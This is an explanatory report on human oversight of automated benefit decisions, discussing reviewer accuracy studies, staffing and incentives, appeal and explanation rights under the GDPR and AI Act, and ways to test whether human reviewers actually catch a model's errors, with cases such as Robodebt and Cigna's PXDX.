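*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this at Google DeepMind. People judged whether an AI model's sentences were accurate, with help from a second AI system that checked the facts by searching the web. The researchers focused on the 280 sentences the fact-checker was least confident about, and varied how much of its work people could see.

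Without help, people were right 71.3% of the time when the fact-checker was right and 61.5% when it was wrong. Seeing only its search results and the quotations it had selected raised these figures to 79.3% and 64.0%, though the second increase could be due to chance. Adding its reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when it was right, but when it was wrong, people did significantly worse than they had without help.

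Showing a confidence score next to the verdict also led people to follow the fact-checker's mistakes, even though the scores were fairly accurate. The scores were more useful for deciding which sentences people should check. The fact-checker alone was right 87.7% of the time. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when people judged the low-confidence sentences instead, and to 91.3% when they also saw the evidence. But several people judged each of these sentences and the majority decided, which a benefits office could seldom afford.

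The advantage of showing evidence disappeared as people became more skilled. In a later round, when they were right 82.7% of the time without help, the evidence made no significant difference. Seeing everything, including the verdict and confidence score, made them less accurate. A screen that helps new caseworkers may therefore hinder them a year later.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) found a similar contrast in decisions about tutoring. Written reasoning from the AI made people significantly more likely to follow its mistakes, while highlighting passages in the text had no notable effect.

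An AI's verdict can still help if people can check it quickly. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues built a tool for courts that handle unpaid debts (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026). If the person sued for a debt doesn't respond, the creditor can ask for a *default judgment*, which is a win without a contest. Court staff then have to check that the paperwork meets the law. The tool gives a verdict on each legal requirement and links it to highlighted quotations in the case file.

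In a trial with 66 law students, those with the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took 26% less time per requirement. They followed some of its mistakes but caught most. A case file had about 55 pages, so checking a date the tool had found was much quicker than looking for one. Errors in checking the balance of the debt fell by 62%, but accuracy barely changed when students checked whether the creditor was asking for more than it had originally claimed.

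The benefits office could copy this by showing the caseworker the bank statement and the rule it seems to break, with the relevant lines marked. A paragraph arguing that the claimant doesn't qualify would probably do more harm.

Other displays have had mixed results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a screen that listed a task's requirements and an AI agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate, so caseworkers' enthusiasm for a new screen is weak evidence that it works. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), showing the AI's intermediate steps helped in some situations, such as hard tasks with misleading advice, but could also make people rely on the AI less. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* reports more success from splitting a question into parts, which people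 answered without seeing the model's answers and without the same tendency to follow its mistakes.

### Judging before seeing the recommendation

An office can also hide the model's recommendation until the caseworker has recorded a decision. Many public bodies show the recommendation first. In Catalonia, for example, officials see a prisoner's risk rating from a tool called RisCanvi and then confirm or change it. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, report that officials disagree with the tool 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk reoffend.

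Agudo and colleagues simulated this kind of process in two experiments. In the first, 150 members of the public read witness statements and judged whether defendants were guilty. A supposed AI system gave the right assessment in two cases and the wrong one in the third. Across the experiments, wrong assessments reduced people's accuracy more when people saw them before making their own judgment.

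Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, found a similar benefit among trainee teachers at a Chinese university. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, half of which came with misleading advice, they chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. When the advice was misleading, the odds of a right answer were 1.9 times as high for trainees who decided before seeing it. If the other group had got half their answers right, the group that decided first would have got about two-thirds right. When the advice was good, deciding first made no statistically significant difference, though the study was too small to rule out a modest disadvantage.

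The method failed in Schlicker and colleagues' study of heart sounds, where doctors who answered first did worse than the others once the system was always wrong. The results may differ because the teachers had all the evidence in writing and had to give a reason, while the doctors had only a short recording and seem to have lost confidence in what they heard. Neither study tested this explanation. A benefits file is more like the teachers' scenarios, so the method is worth trying there.

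The benefits office's reviewers receive only claims that the model recommends refusing, so they know the recommendation before they open the file. The office could mix in 200 claims a month that the model recommends paying, which would take 40 more hours at 12 minutes each. Reviewers would still guess that most files were recommended refusals, but they could no longer be sure about any particular one. They might also find some claimants for whom the model recommended too small a payment.

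### Time and attention

A file that takes a caseworker twenty minutes to read might take only 12 if the office put the relevant documents and rules on one screen. The office can then work out how many reviewers it needs:

1. Reading 1,000 recommended refusals takes 12,000 minutes, or 200 hours a month.
2. After leave, meetings and training, one reviewer has 120 hours a month for files, enough to read 600.
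3. The office therefore needs two reviewers. They have 240 hours between them, which leaves 40 for phone calls, difficult claims or the extra files.
4. If the office allots only 40 hours in all, each file gets 2.4 minutes.

In 2.4 minutes, a caseworker can look at a score and perhaps one document. The office could instead spend the 40 hours reading 200 files properly. If the 200 were chosen at random, they would include about 20 of the 100 wrong refusals, and a reviewer who caught 60% of those would correct 12. Skimming all 1,000 files would correct as many only if it caught at least 12% of the wrong refusals. With either method, close to 90 of the people wrongly refused could still go without their money.

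The Superior Court of Los Angeles County is similarly short of time. Worledge and colleagues estimate that its attorneys spend about four minutes checking each request for a default judgment against more than a dozen requirements. Trained law students working from detailed guidelines needed 14.1 minutes. Of 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment, the researchers found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount.

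The researchers didn't test whether more time would have prevented these mistakes, but a lack of time is a plausible explanation. The court sends up to 30,000 such requests a year to its staff. Giving each one 14 minutes instead of four would take up to about 5,000 more hours a year, or the work of three or four extra reviewers.

Overseers who have enough time may still not pay attention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of driverless vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander. They count this as a lack of self-control, but the remedy is to improve the job rather than look for a more disciplined person. Work psychologists recommend variety, independence and feedback. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on design workshops as well as this research, suggests that satisfying work may also make overseers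 more willing to do the job properly.

Caseworkers could spend half the day reviewing refusals and the other half on ordinary claims. They could also learn what later happened to the people whose refusals they approved. Splitting the day loses some efficiency, because switching between tasks takes time. Test cases planted among the real ones can also keep reviewers alert. If a caseworker approves refusals faster as the afternoon goes on, or approves 30 in the last ten minutes of a shift, the office should change the workload before blaming the caseworker.

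### Intentions and incentives

An overseer with enough power, knowledge and time might still not try to protect anyone. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees university admissions and deliberately overrides high rankings for people of colour. An office can look for such bias by comparing overrides across groups of claimants. More often, managers give well-meaning staff a reason to ignore problems.

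Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared benefit recipients' reported income with tax records, and often sent debt notices when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review, partly because performance targets rewarded the number of notices more than their accuracy. The professionals interviewed by the European Commission's researchers also put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

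The benefits office should therefore not set reviewers a target for files closed. A target for overrides would be no better, because reviewers could meet it by overturning correct refusals. Managers could instead have a second person decide a random sample of files and compare the results.

Reporting rules also affect how overseers decide. Sterz and colleagues note that having to justify decisions can make a person more careful, but that someone who must write a report after each override may avoid overriding. The office can remove this imbalance by asking caseworkers to give a one-sentence reason whether they approve or overturn a refusal. At 30 seconds per decision, this would take about eight hours a month.

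McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that the AI Act requires someone who can override the system, while workplaces penalise that person. The Act may not help much. Article 26 requires that overseers have authority and support, but Sterz and colleagues find little in the Act that corresponds to fitting intentions, because it regulates what people do, not what they want. Managers have to protect overseers themselves, for instance by promising that an honest override that proves wrong won't hurt anyone's pay or promotion.

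### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares it to a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over the system. In Elish's account, this protects the technology's reputation at the person's expense.

One example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, and the readings the operators did have misled them into shutting off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but managers had known for weeks about the clogged filters that started the accident and had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

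Elish describes a similar case, Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they responded wrongly to a recoverable stall. News reports concentrated on the pilots. Two of them had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft, and Airbus had begun replacing the sensors on that model but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane.

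Elish doesn't deny that the operators and pilots made mistakes, but objects that "human error" usually means only the error of the person at the controls, and leaves out the people who designed the controls or set the budget. Not every failure creates a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to its operators that it had delivered no dose. By the time the accidents became public, investigators had spent months on them and had traced them to the manufacturer.

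The four conditions help to decide who is to blame. Sterz and colleagues argue that someone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. A caseworker who had 12 minutes, the full file and the power to override, but approved a wrong refusal without reading it, is responsible for that refusal. A caseworker who had only 2.4 minutes and a score lacked at least the knowledge, so whoever set that time limit bears most of the responsibility.

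To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs the office to have recorded, for each refusal, the caseworker's name, which documents they could see, how many files they had that day, and who decided the staffing. The EDPS recommends that, after a failure, organisations examine the tools, alerts and procedures before they ask why the overseer didn't stop it.

### Whether the savings survive

A finance director could object that the office bought the model to save caseworkers' time, and that two reviewers, training and slower work use up the savings. The objection is strongest when people have to check every output. Deciding all 10,000 claims by hand, at 12 minutes each, would take caseworkers 2,000 hours a month, and the model would save none of that time if they still had to read every claim.

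Reading only the recommended refusals takes 200 hours, so the office would still save 1,800. The disagreement is only over the extra 160 hours that a proper review takes compared with the 40-hour version, which cost €6,400 a month at €40 an hour. With a hit rate of 60%, the proper review would correct 60 wrong refusals instead of 12, at a cost of about €133 for each additional person helped.

The office would also have to pay those 48 people their benefits, so its spending would rise further. The law entitles them to the money, so the extra spending isn't a good reason to leave their files unread. Counting unpaid benefits as savings in the business case would treat the model's mistakes as a reason to use it.

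Better tools can reduce the hours needed. If the 26% time saving from Worledge and colleagues' trial applied here, the 200 hours would fall to about 148. The law students in the trial were new to the work, so experienced caseworkers might save less.

Checking can also prevent later work, such as appeals and corrections. McClune argues that oversight should "cost a little up front and save us a great deal after", and says that some companies now rehire senior staff they had let go, as contractors and often at higher rates, to supervise the software that replaced them. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) measures the effect of skipping checks in a simulation whose reviewers seem to have been language models. Reviewers who believed that only 3% of drafts contained errors, when 30% did, saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but caused an average of 135 minutes of later work. The result assumes that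 each missed error adds 600 minutes of work, and checking would have saved time overall only if that figure were above about 95. An office would need its own estimate of how much work it takes to correct a wrong refusal. If few claimants appeal, that estimate will be low even if the refusals do great harm.

The finance director might still be right that the money would do more good elsewhere. The EDPS warns against using human oversight to justify a defective system, citing IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sometimes recommended unsafe cancer treatments. Its providers relied on doctors to catch the mistakes, but many of the doctors lacked the time or understanding to challenge it. If the software firm could halve the benefits model's wrong refusals for €6,400 a month, 50 more people would get their money without waiting for a caseworker to find the mistake. That is slightly more than the 48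 people the extra reviewing would help.

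## Giving affected people a way to contest a decision

A caseworker with enough time, training and authority will still miss some of the model's mistakes, because the evidence that would reveal them isn't in the file. If the office has lost a payslip or recorded someone else's savings under the claimant's name, the refusal will look correct to the caseworker and probably to a second reader, but the claimant might be able to correct the error in one phone call.

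Claimants also deserve to be heard even when the office is right to refuse them. A refusal may leave them unable to pay the rent, so they can reasonably want to know the reason for it, and want a person to consider their side before it becomes final.

To contest a refusal, a claimant has to know that a model was involved, find out why it recommended refusal, and have a way to respond. Someone then has to decide the claim again from the start. If the appeal exposes a fault in the model, the office should also help others harmed by the same fault, including those who never complained.

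### Telling claimants about the model

When an organisation makes solely automated decisions, the GDPR requires it to tell people so, to give them meaningful information about the logic involved, and to explain the likely consequences. Shany (2025), in *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights*, a white paper from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, suggests that a basic notice should cover the algorithm's task, the types of data it uses and the kinds of output it produces.

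The office should repeat the notice in the refusal letter, next to the deadline and instructions for appealing, because people can easily forget what the claim form said by the time they are refused. Many people don't know their rights. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the American health policy research organisation KFF, cites a KFF survey in which only 40% of people with health insurance believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or independent medical expert, and 51% weren't sure.

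### Reasons that a claimant can use

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk in an automated assessment. Yet the agency disclosed a score that showed very good credit standing, and told her it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court found in 2019 that the agency owed her a better explanation. The agency provided nothing more, and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the court's decision.

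The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed the dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. It held that people subject to solely automated decisions have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must let them understand which of their personal data the system used. A formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Organisations must provide this explanation even when the model is complicated.

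The Court suggested that it may be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. The benefits office could write that the model had recorded savings of €12,000 and would not have recommended refusal if the savings had been below €10,000. The claimant could then reply that the money is exempt compensation for an injury. If the letter gave only a risk score of 0.8, the claimant would not know what to dispute.

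An explanation of this kind can be true but incomplete. If the model also had the wrong address, a claimant who resolved the savings issue could be refused again a month later over the address. The letter should therefore list every ground that would have been enough for refusal on its own. Claimants can also ask for a copy of their personal data to check for errors, even if a caseworker made the decision.

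Shany adds that explanations should reflect how the system reached its result, but accepts that nobody can yet give an accurate and intelligible explanation for some sophisticated systems. In those cases, organisations would have to weigh the system's usefulness against the harm it might do. A benefits office has a simpler test, because its rules define who qualifies. The office shouldn't issue a refusal if a caseworker can't find a reason for it in those rules.

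### When the reasons are a trade secret

The software firm may object that an explanation would reveal how its scoring works. Ranking people above AI systems doesn't resolve this conflict between claimants' rights and owners' interests. Under a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union, the organisation that owes the explanation must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the claimant may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court ruled that out because the interests must be weighed case by case.

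Most claimants don't need a firm's trade secrets to contest a decision. Firms mainly want to protect their formulas, and the Court doesn't regard a formula as an adequate explanation. Telling someone that the model recorded €12,000 in savings reveals little about the scoring method. The conflict with trade secrecy is sharper when a claimant wants to check that the explanation is true. In the Austrian case, a court-appointed expert wanted the agency to disclose its formula, the value it had assigned to each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after the woman's own.

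A judge can examine such material without showing it to the claimant, but this takes time. In a dispute over a contract worth €10 a month, more than five years passed between the Austrian court's decision and the ruling in Luxembourg. Someone without an income can't wait that long, so when the office buys the model, it should secure the right to explain refusals.

### Explanations under the AI Act

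The right to an explanation that the Court described applies only to solely automated decisions. Claimants may therefore lose it if caseworkers take a meaningful part in refusals, even though the model still influences the result.

Article 86 of the AI Act, described on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, would fill this gap. It applies to decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of most listed high-risk systems, whether or not a caseworker is involved. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

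An article from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, argues that Article 86 may have little practical effect because it overlaps with the GDPR and covers only high-risk systems. However, it could be more useful than the GDPR right for people whose claims a caseworker has properly reviewed. Its main weakness is that it entitles them to an explanation but not to a new decision. The explanation can still help them get a new decision elsewhere. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a manual from Austria's social affairs ministry, notes that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or take legal action.

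It is unclear whether claimants can use Article 86 yet. Legislators postponed the main duties for high-risk systems but not this article. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provisions they did not postpone began to apply on 2 August 2026. But the grace period for older systems is worded as an exemption from the Act's rules in general, not only from the postponed duties (reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*). Read literally, this wording could keep the office's present model outside Article 86 until August 2030. The office could avoid the question by voluntarily giving reasons for its decisions.

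### A way to answer and a fresh decision

When an automated decision rests on a contract or on consent, Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives people at least the right to have a human intervene, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. A benefits office would normally rely instead on a law that authorises automated decisions, and that law must contain suitable safeguards. The GDPR's introductory text lists the same three protections, plus an explanation, for every case. But it only guides interpretation, so the office has to check what its national law provides.

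Claimants should be able to answer online, by phone, by post or in person, and should have enough time to get a document from a bank or a former employer. The office should decide the appeals of people who have no other income first, since a late payment can't undo an eviction.

A different caseworker should decide the appeal, because the one who approved the refusal would have to admit a mistake to reverse it. The new caseworker should read the claimant's answer before seeing the model's recommendation, and should be able to order payment the same day. If the new caseworker only confirmed that the first had followed procedure, the appeal would add a second layer of nominal oversight. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) warn in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* that nominal oversight can give a decision false legitimacy.

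### A right to a human decision

Shany's white paper proposes making a fresh look by a person a human right, one of seven in an international AI bill of human rights that would not be legally binding at first. People could insist on a human decision in matters such as benefits, immigration, jobs, credit and medical treatment, but not in trivial ones such as the content of a social media feed. The right would also cover AI recommendations that officials routinely follow. Shany considers the GDPR's exceptions too broad for a full human right. China's data protection law already lets people reject decisions that significantly affect them and that an organisation made only by automated means.

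Shany argues on grounds of dignity that an algorithm treats a person as a set of data and can't feel empathy for them. People may find it humiliating to be under a machine's authority and have no real part in a decision about their own lives. This argument has some merit, but a caseworker who spends 2.4 minutes on a risk score also treats the claimant as data. The argument seems to support a hearing before someone who can change the result more than it supports having a person make every initial decision.

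Accountability is another reason to have a person decide appeals. When many companies have contributed to a system that behaves unpredictably, a harmed person may be unable to find anyone responsible, and Shany fears that this could weaken the right to an effective remedy. A named official who decides the appeal can be required to give reasons, even if a model made the first decision.

A claimant who mainly wants the right answer might prefer the machine. If a model wrongly refuses 20 people a month where caseworkers would wrongly refuse 60, choosing a caseworker would triple the average claimant's risk of a wrongful refusal. Shany acknowledges that people may have good reason to demand AI systems that work better than humans, including for prompt access to benefits. Where safeguards exist, Shany would respect a clear preference for AI when possible, except in matters such as criminal cases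 and life-and-death medical decisions, where society has its own interest in keeping people closely involved.

Shany thinks an accessible and effective appeal to a person can satisfy the right. The benefits office could therefore let an accurate model decide first, if the law permits, and have a caseworker hear appeals from anyone who thinks the decision was wrong. This would keep most of the model's accuracy. Some people would still object to having a machine judge them, so the office could let them opt out from the start. If 200 of the 10,000 claimants did so, deciding their claims at 12 minutes each would take 40 hours a month.

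Shany also proposes a right to human contact in sensitive situations, such as between doctor and patient, teacher and student, or welfare officer and claimant. An appeal that a caseworker decides on paper would provide a human decision but no contact. A claimant whom the office correctly refused may still need to ask a person what other help they can get with the rent.

### Who appeals and how often they win

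An appeals process protects only the people who use it. American health insurers publish some of the best figures on how often people appeal. These insurers often require *prior authorization*, meaning they must approve care before the patient receives it, and some use AI to review the requests. The figures cover all denials, whether or not AI played a part.

Medicare Advantage insurers, whose private health plans cover more than half of the people in America's Medicare programme, fully or partly denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part. Appeals therefore changed about 9% of all denials, or roughly 380,000.

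The newest figures, for 2025, are in KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). They cover non-urgent requests to the largest insurers, so they aren't directly comparable with those for 2024. They also cover Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, and the Marketplace, where people buy their own insurance. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) reports a government inspector general's findings about care after a hospital stay.

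| Denials | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all requests, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, largest insurers, 2025 | Not reported | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, largest insurers, 2025 | Not reported | 47% |
| Marketplace, largest insurers, 2025 | Not reported | 43% |
| Medicare Advantage, skilled nursing facilities | 18% | 95% |
| Medicare Advantage, inpatient rehabilitation | 31% | 43% |
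| Medicare Advantage, long-term care hospitals | 36% | 36% |
| Marketplace, bills for care already given, 2024 | Under 1% | About 34% |

A successful appeal may mean that the insurer should have approved the request initially. KFF notes that it may also mean the original request lacked a document that the insurer needed and the patient's side had. Both are good reasons to let people appeal.

People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the success rates don't show that insurers wrongly denied 80% of the requests that nobody appealed. The figures for care after a hospital stay fit this explanation, since appeals succeeded least often where they were most common, but the Marketplace bills don't, because hardly anyone appealed and insurers still upheld about two-thirds of the denials they reviewed.

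The rules of the appeal may matter too. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in the other two programmes. The inspector general has suggested that this may lead Medicare Advantage insurers to look more closely at the first appeal. KFF adds that insurers may prefer to reverse a denial because losing before the independent reviewer hurts their quality ratings. The programmes differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that automatic review has this effect, but a benefits office could adopt the same rule by sending every refusal it upholds on appeal to an outside tribunal.

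### Helping people who didn't appeal

Suppose the benefits office's caseworkers catch half of the model's 100 wrong refusals, and wrongly refused claimants appeal about as often, and as successfully, as Medicare Advantage patients did in 2024:

1. Internal review leaves 50 wrong refusals.
2. One person in ten appeals, which makes 5 appeals.
3. Of these, 80% succeed, so 4 people get their money.
4. The other 46 refusals stand.

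The office would help only one more person by deciding every justified appeal correctly, but four more by raising the share of people who appeal from one in ten to two in ten. Clearer letters and a phone line may therefore help more people than better appeal reviewers.

Some of the remaining 855 people, whom the office correctly refused, will appeal too. If one in ten did, the office would receive about 91 appeals in all. If it rejected every unjustified appeal, only about 4% would succeed. A manager might take this low success rate as proof that the model was nearly perfect, even though 46 people were wrongly going without money.

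Reopening cases automatically would help many of those 46. Suppose again that 40 of the 100 wrong refusals go to self-employed people because the model misreads irregular incomes. After internal review, 20 of them remain among the 50, and about two of the five appeals come from this group. When one succeeds, a caseworker looks into the error and finds the fault. The office then rereads every refusal of a self-employed person, whether or not they appealed. If it corrects 80% of the 20, 16 people get their money, and the other appeals add about two. That makes about 18 people instead of 4, and leaves 32 wrong refusals instead of 46.

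If the office had refused 125 self-employed people that month, rereading their files at 12 minutes each would have taken 25 hours. At €40 an hour, that would have cost €1,000, or about €70 for each of the 14 extra people it helped.

This works only if someone affected by the fault appeals and wins. Each person has an 8% chance of doing both, so with 20 people affected, there is about an 81% chance that at least one succeeds in a given month. If a fault affected only three people a month, the chance would be about 22%, and the fault could easily go unnoticed for half a year. Once the office finds such a fault, it should reopen cases back to the month the fault began.

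Article 22(3) and Article 86 don't require any of this, because they give rights that individuals have to invoke. Shany observes that many AI harms are so dispersed and hard to see that human rights procedures built around individual victims are largely ineffective against them. The office would therefore have to adopt automatic reopening as its own policy, unless national law already requires it.

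The same fault may also have led the office to overpay some self-employed people. If it used the reopened files to demand the excess back, claimants would have a reason not to report mistakes. Where the law allows, the office could avoid this by promising not to reclaim money from people who couldn't have known about the model's error.

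## Testing whether the oversight works

Appeals can reveal a fault, but only after someone has lost money and complained. An office that wants to find faults sooner has to test its overseers while they work. In several well-known failures, a person had approved each decision, but the approvals didn't show how many mistakes the overseers had caught.

### What the override rate leaves out

Many offices already count overrides, because their software records them. In the benefits office, a caseworker who catches half of the 100 wrong refusals and overturns 5% of the 900 correct ones makes 95 overrides, or 9.5% of all 1,000 refusals. Someone who overrode 9.5% of refusals at random, without opening a file, would have the same override rate.

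| Caseworker | Wrong refusals corrected | Correct refusals overturned | Override rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows facts the model lacks | 80 | 9 | 8.9% | 29 |
| Catches half the errors | 50 | 45 | 9.5% | 95 |
| Overrides at random | About 10 | About 85 | 9.5% | About 175 |

A manager who saw only the override rates might think that the best of the three was the least diligent.

A very low override rate is more informative if the office knows roughly how often the model is wrong. Each override corrects at most one error, so if 10% of the model's refusals are wrong and caseworkers override 1% of all refusals, they catch at most a tenth of the errors. A high override rate doesn't show that caseworkers are catching most errors, because most of the overrides could themselves be mistakes.

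### Inserting cases with known errors

The most direct test is to give caseworkers some refusals that the office knows to be wrong and count how many they overturn. Closed claims that claimants won on appeal are a good source. Someone outside the review team changes the names and dates, puts the model's original recommendation back on the screen, and mixes the files into the normal queue. The payment system has to recognise the test files so that nobody receives a letter about them.

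The inserted errors should resemble the ones the model makes. If the office used only obvious errors, such as a refusal of someone with no income, caseworkers would score well and still miss cases where the model misreads a self-employed person's income. Appeals are an imperfect source of errors to insert because they include few that claimants don't notice.

Suppose the office inserts 20 wrong refusals a month for three months and caseworkers catch 30 of the 60. Their estimated hit rate is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 37% to 63%, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value 95 times in 100. To narrow the margin to 5 points either way, the office would need about 385 inserted errors, which would take more than a year and a half at 20 a month.

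Sixty cases are still enough to show that oversight exists in name only. If caseworkers caught only 3 of the 60, their true hit rate would almost certainly be below 15%, which is precise enough for a manager to act on. But 60 cases are too few to show whether a new screen has raised the rate from 50% to 55%, and far too few to rank individual caseworkers, who would have seen only about 30 each.

Inserting errors also changes the performance being measured, because people find more errors when errors are more common. Adding 20 wrong refusals to the 10 that a better model makes would triple the number and probably make caseworkers more alert, so a one-off test would overstate how well they normally do. The office can avoid this by inserting errors continually, so that caseworkers always work under the test conditions. It should tell them that some files are tests without saying which, because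 a secret test would damage trust once somebody discovered it.

### Deciding a sample again

Test cases inserted among real files show whether caseworkers catch errors the office already knows about. To find other errors, a second person has to decide a random sample of real files without seeing the first decision.

In the example, the caseworker approves 905 refusals a month, of which 50 are wrong, and overrides 95. The office could draw 100 of the approved refusals at random, add all 95 overrides, and shuffle them so that the second reader can't tell which are which. Adding 25 files where the model recommended payment would help hide its recommendation. At 12 minutes each, the 220 files would take 44 hours to read.

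The second reader checks every override, so the count of correct refusals that the caseworker overturned by mistake has no sampling error. The sample of 100 approved refusals gives a less precise estimate of how many wrong ones got through. About 6 of the 100 would be wrong, which is compatible with about 20 to 115 wrong refusals in the whole month. After three months and 300 files, the range would narrow to about 30 to 80 a month.

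The second reader makes mistakes too. If they wrongly objected to 5% of the correct refusals in the sample, they would flag about five errors that didn't exist, almost as many as the real ones, so someone more senior should settle each disagreement. The second reader also can't see a payslip that the office has lost, so for perhaps 20 of the files, staff should call the claimant and ask whether the facts are right.

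### Timing decisions and comparing groups

Time per file is easy to measure if the software records when a caseworker opens a file and when they decide. The average can mislead, because a caseworker who spends 20 minutes on half the files and 4 minutes on the rest averages 12 minutes, the same as one who reads every file properly. The office should therefore look at the fastest decisions and at whether the caseworker opened the documents. A very short time proves that nobody read the file, but a long one may only mean that the caseworker took a break with the file open.

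Comparing groups can reveal errors that look random when files are reviewed one at a time. Suppose, as before, that the model refuses 125 self-employed people a month and 40 of those refusals are wrong, an error rate of 32%, compared with about 7% for everyone else. If caseworkers override 9.5% of refusals in both groups, they are missing most of the wrong refusals of self-employed people.

A random sample of 100 refusals would contain only about 12 self-employed people. The office would do better to draw 60 files from each group. About 19 would be wrong in one group and 4 in the other, a gap too large to be due to chance. The comparison also needs the second reader's decisions, because refusal rates can differ when more people in one group don't qualify, and override rates can differ when caseworkers are suspicious of one group.

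### Rehearsing the stop

An office can't find out whether it can stop its model by reading the manual. In a rehearsal, someone plants a fault in a copy of the system, for instance by making it refuse everyone with a particular type of pension, and staff record how long each step takes:

1. Someone notices the fault.
2. A person with the authority to do so orders a stop.
3. The model stops issuing recommendations and no more letters go out.
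4. Staff list the people whom the fault affected.
5. Caseworkers start deciding claims by hand.

The rehearsal should take place without warning and at an awkward time, such as a Friday afternoon when the manager is on leave. Many delays will probably happen because people don't know who is allowed to give the order.

The last step may be the hardest. With 10,000 claims a month, about 500 arrive each working day. At 12 minutes each, they would take 100 hours, so the office would need about 17 caseworkers with six hours a day for files. An office with only two reviewers would discover that it couldn't keep up with the claims after switching the model off. It could then train other staff in advance and decide which claims to handle first, starting with those from people who have no other income.

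Apart from the rehearsal, the tests would take about 48 hours a month, including four for the inserted files. At €40 an hour, they would cost €1,920 a month, about a quarter of the cost of reviewing the refusals.

### Cigna's bulk refusals

The American health insurer Cigna used a system called PXDX, which compared each treatment with a list of the diagnoses for which the company would pay. If they didn't match, the claim went to a company doctor to be refused. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said that the doctors signed the refusals in batches without opening the patient's file.

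Internal records showed that one doctor had refused 121,000 claims in two months. Even if that doctor had spent eight hours every working day on these claims alone, each would have received about ten seconds. The company tracked these totals and sent its doctors monthly scorecards of how many cases they had handled, so it already had the data for the timing test but used them to measure output.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It added that nobody was denied care, because its reviews took place after treatment. It later described the report as "riddled with factual errors", according to the Becker's article *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, which also mentions a lawsuit in California.

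Speed alone doesn't show how many refusals were wrong. A matching list might be accurate, and a former executive who helped to create the system said it identified claims the company had a right to refuse. One patient, himself a doctor, appealed against a $350 bill for a blood test, and seven months after the test an outside reviewer found that the test had been necessary. But Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal, so appeals were little help in judging the other refusals.

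ProPublica reported that the congresswoman Cathy McMorris Rodgers wrote to the company suggesting that PXDX might be leaving patients with bills that their insurance should have covered. She cited other refusals, about 80% of which were overturned, but those may not have been comparable to the PXDX refusals. If independent doctors had decided a few hundred of the PXDX claims again, with the patients' files open, the results would have shown roughly how often claims were wrongly refused.

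### Poland's profiling of unemployed people

Clerks in Poland's employment offices could override the formula that sorted unemployed people into three groups, but they seldom did. *Poland*, an account by AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions, cites early statistics in which clerks overrode just under 1 in 100 results. The clerks lacked time and feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned their decision.

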